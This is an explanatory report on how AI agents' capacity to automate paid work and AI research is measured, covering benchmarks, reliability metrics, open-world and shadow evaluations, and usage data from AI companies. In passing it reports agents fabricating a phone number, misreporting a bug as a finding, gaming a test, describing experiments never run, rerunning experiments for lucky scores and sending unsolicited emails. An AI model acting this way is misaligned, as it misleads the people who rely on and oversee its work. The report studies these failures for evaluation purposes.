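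That does not mean it could have done nearly half of these people's jobs, because GDPval tasks are one-shot. The model gets a precise request with all the necessary files, submits its work once and never asks a question. In a job, people often have to work out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

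They also measured how much time experts could save, and this is probably their most useful result for the dispute. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt. Suppose she tries the model once and does the task herself if the attempt isn't good enough. Her expected time is

model's time + reviewing time + (1 − success rate) × time to do it herself

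GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and Patwardhan and colleagues used its 39% win rate as the success rate. Adding 109 minutes for the expert's review and 0.61 × 404 minutes for redoing failed work gives a total of about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. At the same speeds, a model that succeeded less than about 28% of the time would slow the expert down, and one that always succeeded would make her only 3.6 times as fast if she kept reviewing everything. These estimates are rough, since people get quicker at reviewing and can correct a bad draft instead of starting again. But most of the gain that worriers expect depends on people no longer checking the work.

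Expert grading is slow and expensive, so both benchmarks' developers tried replacing the experts with AI. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors all lean the same way, as they did on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge on older models until its scores matched the human ones, then tried it on two new models. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where people gave 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% where people gave 8.33%. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which agents are still bad at. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is good enough for comparing two models, but not for settling a bet on whether a model will pass 50%.

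How models rank can depend on the test. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Opus 5.5, but Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval.

### When an employer tests agents on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for revision.

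Agents did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Automatic tests of the code might have missed this mistake, and a manager who read only the conclusion might have believed it.

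In November, Hong and colleagues repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). They tested six models, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities. None met the employee standard. This result supports skeptics, because even Fable 5.2, which had just doubled the record for freelance projects, fell short. But Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that agents master, agents will keep failing the rest, even as they take over more of the staff's work.

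### Whether the agent would do it again

Average scores also don't show how failures are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability in four groups, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can cause serious harm. The researchers are all at Princeton and include Narayanan as well as Kapoor, so the work comes from one side of the dispute.

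| Property | What the tester wants to know | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Does it cope with rephrased requests, faulty tools and changed data formats? | Accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where success is 1 and failure 0 |
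| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time and still differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its consistency is 1. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Only the first could be left unsupervised on the tasks it is good at. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money across runs.

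Predictability requires more than calibration. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. For that, it must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. They average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

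They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent did every task five times. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved, and recent models broke fewer rules, although they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. Consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Discrimination improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when a request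 was harmlessly reworded.

A worrier can fairly object that the consistency measure can fall when an agent becomes far more useful. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect 1, but if a better model then succeeds four times out of five, consistency falls to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to measure reliability separately from capability. But consistency can therefore stagnate while agents learn many new tasks, and should recover only once they have mastered them. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and predates Fable 5.2. It is good evidence that higher accuracy had not brought much reliability by mid-2026, but weaker evidence that this will continue.

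### How far a higher score should move each side

The best agents now finish about two in five paid projects to a client's standard, so anyone who said in 2025 that agents could not do this should drop the claim. Better scaffolds and larger budgets contributed to the rise, but this matters little when judging what agents can do, since customers can use them too. Skeptics should also say now what they would conclude from a score of 80%. Any who would dismiss that score because freelance projects are too self-contained should have raised the objection when the score was 2.5%.

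Worriers should not read 41.3% as the share of freelance work that people can hand over, because a client who doesn't know beforehand which projects will succeed has to check all of them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because somebody reviews its work, but unacceptable on its own. A rising automation rate supports a claim about autonomy only if reliability rises with it or if mistakes have minor consequences.

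Even an agent with a perfect score would not have been tested on much of what makes a job hard to hand over. Each project comes with a brief and files with enough information to finish it, whereas an employee may rely on years of decisions that nobody wrote down. Open-world evaluations, in which people study an agent's logs from one or a few long real tasks, can include more of this context. Both benchmarks also leave out work that depends on other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and project management, for example, and GDPval has no tasks that require talking to anyone.

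No one has to answer for mistakes on GDPval, either. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The win rate counts a false diagnosis and a dull slide deck equally, as losses. An employer would consider the false diagnosis far worse, and might refuse to hand over the job because of that 3% alone.

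Finally, the projects are all in the past, and demand for freelance work is shifting. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients want new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Agents could therefore complete nearly all of the 240 projects while people moved on to new work, much as in the expanding pie model of AI research.

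## Setting one long, open-ended task and studying what the agent does

Some researchers give an agent a single long task without a complete brief and set of files, then study everything it did to see how it coped. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* and describe it along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Open-world evaluation | Benchmark |
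|---|---|---|
| Openness | Real setting, such as a live website | Sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) |
| Length | Days or weeks of human work | Minutes or hours |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | Dozens or hundreds |
| Human intervention | People may help the agent past an obstacle | People only set up the test |
| Method of evaluation | Close study of the logs | Average score |

An evaluation doesn't have to match the middle column in every row. Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Claude wrote a compiler in a sandbox, because it was one long task with some human help and a qualitative assessment. GDPval comes close because experts grade the work, but they look only at the finished product, not at how the agent produced it.

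Benchmarks can overstate what agents can do. A program can score a task only if somebody has specified it precisely, and developers can then train models on tasks just like it. Some benchmark platforms, such as Harbor, are also training platforms, so a model may have trained on similar questions even if the test questions are secret. Benchmarks also leave out most of the surprises of real work.

Benchmarks can also understate an agent's ability. An agent may be able to fill in a form but score zero because the website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep out bots. In an open-world evaluation, somebody can solve the puzzle and let the agent carry on, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks. The compiler cost about $20,000, which is too much to spend on every item in a benchmark. A benchmark also measures average performance, whereas people who want an early warning need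 to know the best an agent can do with enough money and support.

Nobody can repeat an open-world evaluation under the same conditions. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so these evaluations are unsuitable for ranking models.

### An app in Apple's store

Kapoor and colleagues introduced the method and CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that runs such evaluations. Its 17 members come from universities, government, nonprofits and industry, and have a range of expectations about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conceived the project, and Kokotajlo and Cotra took part in conversations that informed it.

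For the first experiment, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test coding, so the team was more interested in the other steps, such as obtaining certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling out Apple's forms and satisfying its reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with a virtual Mac and its own email and developer accounts. Setup took about eight hours of human work, and two dry runs exposed bugs before the real attempt.

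The agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. Building and submitting the app accounted for only about $25 of the roughly $1,000 in model costs. Nearly all the rest went to checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent decided on its own to change how it checked, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

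People stepped in five times. The team attributes four of these to Apple's requirements or the team's own setup, such as a login step that Apple deliberately closes to software. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had already received the login details it couldn't find. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, perhaps because the team had told it this was an evaluation. The team noticed this only in a later round of log review, and Apple approved the app anyway. The app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

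As a test of capability, this was very nearly a success, and the team warned Apple four weeks before publication that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way. The invented number is evidence about propensity. It did no harm in a breathing app but could be serious in a tax return. A pass–fail score would have missed it, because the only criterion was whether the app got published. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test didn't show whether the agent could handle a dispute with them.

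### A compiler, a browser and a shop

The app experiment had a clear criterion for success. Some earlier experiments did not, and people drew opposite conclusions from them.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, who had organized the joint Asterisk essay, had Claude write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates code people write into instructions a computer can run. Claude's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed a large fraction of the standard tests. A month earlier, Wilson Lin at the software company Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents work nonstop on a web browser for a week. They wrote over a million lines of code, and their browser could display simple websites. Users then reported basic faults in both programs. For example, the compiler failed to compile "hello world", the traditional beginner's exercise, without extra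 setup.

Both experiments were impressive successes as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but both fell well short as attempts to produce software that people could use. Neither Carlini nor Lin had specified which aim they had, so a worrier could cite the Linux kernel and a skeptic could cite "hello world". Kapoor and colleagues offer this explanation but do not blame Carlini or Lin, because hardly anyone had run such tests before.

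Anthropic's office shop experiment can be read in the same two ways. In June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. In a second phase with newer models, Anthropic reported a profit every week, but Wall Street Journal journalists still persuaded the agent to give everything away. A worrier can point to the move from losses to profits, and a skeptic can answer that no owner would keep a manager whom customers can persuade to give away the stock. If Anthropic had said in advance whether the agent only had to make money from ordinary customers or also had to withstand hostile ones, the two sides could at least have agreed on whether it passed.

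### Two research questions, six days each

AI research automation is harder to test this way, because few people can tell whether an agent has answered an open research question well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

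The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. A few have passed, but acceptance is partly luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice ran an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

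Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, by a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its task was to design a detector that raises an alarm when new data make such a model much less accurate.

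The agent for each question was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. It had $3,000 in model credit, separate credit for GPUs (the chips that run AI experiments), and six days, including a one-day extension. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools. People intervened to work around a bug in OpenClaw, grant the extra day and ask for a more readable final draft, but they gave no advice on the research.

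The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Twelve collaborators had made forecasts beforehand, and of the 11 who forecast whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, 9 expected it to. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers.

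| Criterion | Personality traits | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The collaborators' median forecast had been a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. They had also given a 60% chance of a more moderate success, meaning a novel and defensible answer or one that impressed the reviewer. Whether the agents achieved this is debatable, because the reviewers liked the literature reviews and a few minor findings, but neither agent really answered its question. The criterion for moderate success was too loose to show which forecasters were right.

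### Five ways the research went wrong

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues report spending over a hundred hours studying the logs and identify five recurring failures.

The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They abandoned promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

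The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. But the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running the better experiment they needed.

The agents seldom backtracked far enough. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then stuck to its negative result, even though it had over 100 hours left. Its instructions required a paper and gave it no way to abstain, which may have encouraged this.

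Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour because they learned from human data.

Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

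The coauthors disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or a tendency to stick with an early conclusion. The cause matters for forecasts because a better scaffold could plausibly fix forgotten instructions and unspent budgets within months, while poor judgment may require a better model.

To check whether the scaffold had caused the poor results, the team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a scaffold from the model's own developer, OpenAI. The time and model budget stayed the same, and a loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. This time it spent the $3,000 too fast, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset with the kind of shift it was supposed to detect, whereas Claude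 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

### How much two rejections prove

Two failures rule out very little. An agent that wrote acceptable papers 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). But even two results can favor one forecast over another. Suppose worriers had given each paper a 60% chance of acceptance and skeptics 10%. Two rejections would then shift the odds toward the skeptics' forecast by a factor of (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4), or about 5. The real shift should be smaller, since both runs used the same model and scaffold and may have failed for the same reason.

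The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, remarked in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper", but the agent had never seen that paper, so this is hardly a fault. The graders also coauthored the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, who cowrote the original detector paper, is on CRUX's core team. These are real weaknesses, but they probably didn't decide the outcome, because the agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form, found many of the same faults.

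The project's leaders, Narayanan and Kapoor, are also parties to the dispute. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have noticed failures more readily when these fitted their expectations. To limit this bias, they recruited collaborators with other views, recorded forecasts beforehand and released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public. For future evaluations, they would like opponents on the core team.

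Human help is less of a problem when an agent fails than when it succeeds. The team gave the extra day and asked for clearer writing to get the best possible result, so this help is unlikely to explain the low grades. In March 2026, by contrast, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Kapoor and colleagues report that both agents failed on their own and gamed the test, but that Anthropic's succeeded with human guidance. Anyone who heard only about the success would overestimate what the agent could do alone.

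There is no human comparison, and adding more papers would not provide one. The original research took months and used far more computing power. Nobody knows what grade a competent researcher new to the question would get after six days.

### Replies from the other side, and newer models

People who expect fast automation can object that the scaffold held the agents back. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from Nature, mentions an expert who thought a stricter scaffold would fix some of the problems. Scaffolds can make a large difference. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how two OpenAI researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. They let the model keep its private reasoning between actions and condensed older material instead of dropping it. The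 OpenClaw bug also reset the detector agent 14 times and the personality agent five times, and each time the agent lost some of its accumulated context.

The repeat in Codex weakens this objection, as do the very similar failures of the agents with five and 14 resets. After the pilot runs, the team had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold, but it had little success. Still, 11 of the 12 collaborators had said beforehand that a stronger scaffold would or might fix a failure, so the objection doesn't come only from worriers.

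A better reply is that fast progress may not need open-ended research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed the shadow evaluations, to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods the agents found beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. If most AI research can be turned into problems with a score, worriers can accept the two shadow rejections and still keep their forecasts.

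Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology expects agents to speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making models more efficient, but does not expect those gains to lead to broad self-improvement. The two sides therefore need to find out what share of research has such a measure, which they cannot learn from more shadow evaluations.

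The models are also out of date. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. On November 10, Kapoor and colleagues still presented the August rejections as their first results on AI research and said they planned to repeat the evaluations with improved models and scaffolds. Meanwhile, other teams have run similar tests.

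In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique and compared the gain with that of a recent technique from a human-written paper. The agents were free to choose their approach, but the result was measurable. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the human-written paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human gain, apparently by copying known methods. Fable 5 achieved none of it, although Anthropic's restrictions may have contributed. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human-written paper in training but still did not match its gain. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress exceptionally fast.

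A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and the conditions that a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The agents probably worked on the same directions, but even if we count only 15 independent attempts, a success rate above about 18% is unlikely. This is much stronger evidence than two rejections, though it is mostly about other sciences.

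The results on honesty differ between tests. In Welleck's, 114 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Owen and Bye caught both of their main agents rerunning nearly identical experiments to get better scores by luck. The shadow evaluations found no such cheating in the final papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case. Such instructions may explain part of the difference.

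The most favorable recent result is in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026). An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions about social problems and completed a paper in each of five runs, with no research advice from people. Fujimura reported every run, unlike most demonstrations of this kind. But because the agent chose its own questions, it could pick ones it was able to answer. Also, the outside reviewers who judged the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop were AI models. In the shadow evaluations, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

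The company Prime Intellect found large differences between recent models in how they choose experiments and interpret noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. For now, the evidence on open-ended research favors the skeptics. But none of it covers Fable 5.2, so worriers can fairly ask for a new test before anyone applies these results to the models of late 2026.

### A checklist for a test that both sides accept

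*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Skeptics and worriers should agree on the answers before the agent starts. The steps below combine CRUX's advice with fixes for the problems in its experiments.

1. Write the goal in one sentence, with a pass mark. "The compiler builds these ten programs without changes" tests whether the software is usable, while "The agents keep making progress for a week" tests endurance.

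2. Let both sides choose the task together. Each should write down the probability of success and what it would conclude from either result, so that the test can also serve as a registered prediction.

3. Fix the model, the scaffold, the time and the budget. Give the worriers a say in the scaffold, since they are the ones likely to blame it for a failure. Use different tasks for the dry runs, so that nobody tunes the scaffold to the question.

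4. List the help that people may give, such as solving CAPTCHAs or restarting crashed software. Record every intervention with its reason, and report separately what the agent had achieved before any help that wasn't on the list.

5. Give a few researchers who are new to the question the same time and budget. Put all the papers into the same format and remove the names, so that graders don't know which ones an AI wrote.

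6. Add graders who took no part in the original paper or the evaluation. The original authors know the question best, but other experts are less likely to favor the authors' approach.

7. Monitor the agent while it works. In one long-running project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and reading the logs afterwards is too late to stop that.

8. Have each side study the logs and write its own account of what went wrong before they compare notes. Then publish the logs, so that outsiders can check both accounts.

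9. Decide on the number of runs beforehand and report all of them, with their costs. One success in twenty attempts can show that something is possible, but it does not show that anyone could rely on it.

10. Treat the result as evidence about one model in one scaffold, and schedule a repeat for the next major release. Keep some unpublished questions in reserve for it, because a question stops being a fair test once the original paper is public.

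## Observing how much AI agents do without people in actual use

An agent can pass a test and still change little at a company if nobody trusts it with important work or if checking its results takes too long. Records of actual use show how much work people hand over, and whether they hand over more as models improve. Anthropic likewise argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do, but not how much the models speed up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies.

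Use normally lags behind capability because people need time to adapt to a new model. The delay is short inside AI companies, where researchers often start using a model before its release and know its weaknesses. But some signs of autonomy appear late even there. If agents took over research quickly, a company might sideline its researchers before it changed its hiring, and its employment figures would still look normal. A worrier can fairly object that such evidence may come too late to serve as a warning.

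### The CSET indicators

Toner and colleagues used ideas from CSET's workshop to draw up a list of 14 indicators of AI research automation. They marked which ones seemed especially valuable and which seemed especially feasible to collect now.

| Category | Indicator | Valuable | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI capabilities | Tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| | Messy tasks | Yes | |
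| | Learning new facts, skills and ideas on the fly | Yes | |
| Benchmarks for AI research | Software and hardware engineering | | Yes |
| | Conducting experiments | | Yes |
| | Coming up with ideas | | |
| | Strategy and leadership | | |
| Signs inside AI companies | How companies divide their research spending | | |
| | Whom they hire and lay off | | |
| | Size and sophistication of tasks they delegate to AI | Yes | |
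| | What tasks the research involves | | |
| | Gap between internal and public models | | Yes |
| | Measurements of research progress | Yes | Yes |
| | Researchers' impressions | Yes | Yes |

The first two categories can give early warning, since a model must be able to do a task before anyone can rely on it. The four benchmark indicators are ordered from coding up to running a research program. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and feared that little evidence of progress at those levels would appear until shortly before full automation. They suggested tracking how long AI takes to move from one level to the next.

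Only the third category describes real use. Its indicators tend to lag behind events, and Toner and colleagues give three reasons why the evidence is also patchy. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting it. Much of it is commercially sensitive, because how a company uses its own models may give it a competitive advantage. Companies may also release figures selectively to support a story that attracts investors.

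Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the choice of which details to publish can matter. The public version described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most to anyone watching the threshold.

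Researchers' impressions are easy to collect but can easily be wrong. Anthropic's February decision relied on a survey of 16 employees, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR had also found in its own research that people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

Measurements of research progress are harder to distort, but they depend on which models are included. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low,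 or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this reading out. The gap between internal and public models deserves more weight than its single mark in the table suggests, because it affects how outsiders should interpret other indicators.

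In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published curves of their pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later training that teaches it to write code or act as an assistant. CSET's list includes a related measure, the computing power needed to reach a fixed loss. A curve of loss over time is less informative because loss also falls when a company buys more chips. Readers would need to know how much computing power went into each model to tell whether research has sped up. Even then, the curve would not reflect what agents learn in later training.

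### Code that Claude writes and research that it leads

Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The Next Web's June article *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave a lower share. According to the filing, code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was also more than 45 times the 2024 level. Companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so the filing's figures probably deserve more trust than a promotional post, though it is harder to say what they imply.

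If Claude wrote 90% of the code and engineers kept writing the other 10% at their old speed, there would be ten times as much code as before. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, includes a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive at that share, because AI lets people easily generate large amounts of low-value code.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, examined what an earlier figure of eight times as much code per engineer implied for the speed of research. In part of his argument, he supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that progress requires coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase, let alone a 45-fold one, therefore means that the other work doesn't limit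 progress so strictly or that much of the code isn't needed. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modeling assumptions and conclusion.

The share of code also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A long stretch of unassisted work can therefore reflect the skill of the person who gave the instruction.

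This division of labor helps explain how Claude could write about nine-tenths of the code while leading only about a quarter of the research and development work. The share Claude led was estimated at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. In that estimate, Claude "leads" a task even though a person gives the instruction and supervises.

That can involve very different amounts of human direction. For example, a researcher might spend a week working out which experiment is worth running, then describe it to Claude in two lines. Claude runs the experiment and writes up the result. Claude would be listed as leading the experiment, even though the researcher made the hardest decision. A skeptic can suspect that much of the 26% looks like this, but the rise since February is harder to dismiss. If the same grader rated both months and overrated Claude's role by the same amount in each, the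 rise should remain.

Anthropic published the figure alongside measurements of how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. The oversight measurements help readers interpret the 26%. If Claude's share grows while people check its work as much as before, Anthropic has delegated more work without giving up much control. If people also check less, the agents have become more autonomous in use, whether or not that autonomy is warranted.

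### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public study of AI agent use outside an AI company's own research. It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, in Claude Code and in products that other companies build on Claude. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long turns last, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

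| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds |
| Longest 0.1% of turns, October 2025 to January 2026 | From under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% for new users; over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users; about 9% for experienced ones |

Experienced users approve more and interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But a user who interrupts in 9% of turns may still overlook many mistakes in the rest.

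The logs cannot show whether people read what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. Users might approve that often because nearly all the actions are fine, or because they have stopped looking. The programmer Simon Willison thinks approval fatigue is real and doesn't expect people to act safely when they must click "OK" every few steps. A company could tell these explanations apart by inserting a few harmless but obviously wrong requests and counting how often users reject them.

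Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment. Stopping to ask also complicates any measure based on running time, because an agent that sensibly asks has a shorter turn than one that guesses and continues.

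All these measures mix users' trust in a model with the model's capability. The longest turns grew smoothly, even when new models came out, which suggests that users were giving the same models more freedom. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January, though Claude had presumably not become less capable. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. A faster model would also shorten turns, despite being better.

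Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours about half the time, while only 0.1% of turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these numbers are not directly comparable, and the gap is smaller than it looks because the first measures human working time and the second measures Claude's running time. If Claude works five times as fast as a person, it does three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes. Users also have good reason not to hand over five-hour tasks that Claude would fail half the time. The typical turn of 45 seconds does suggest unused capability, but much of the overhang may be due to sensible caution.

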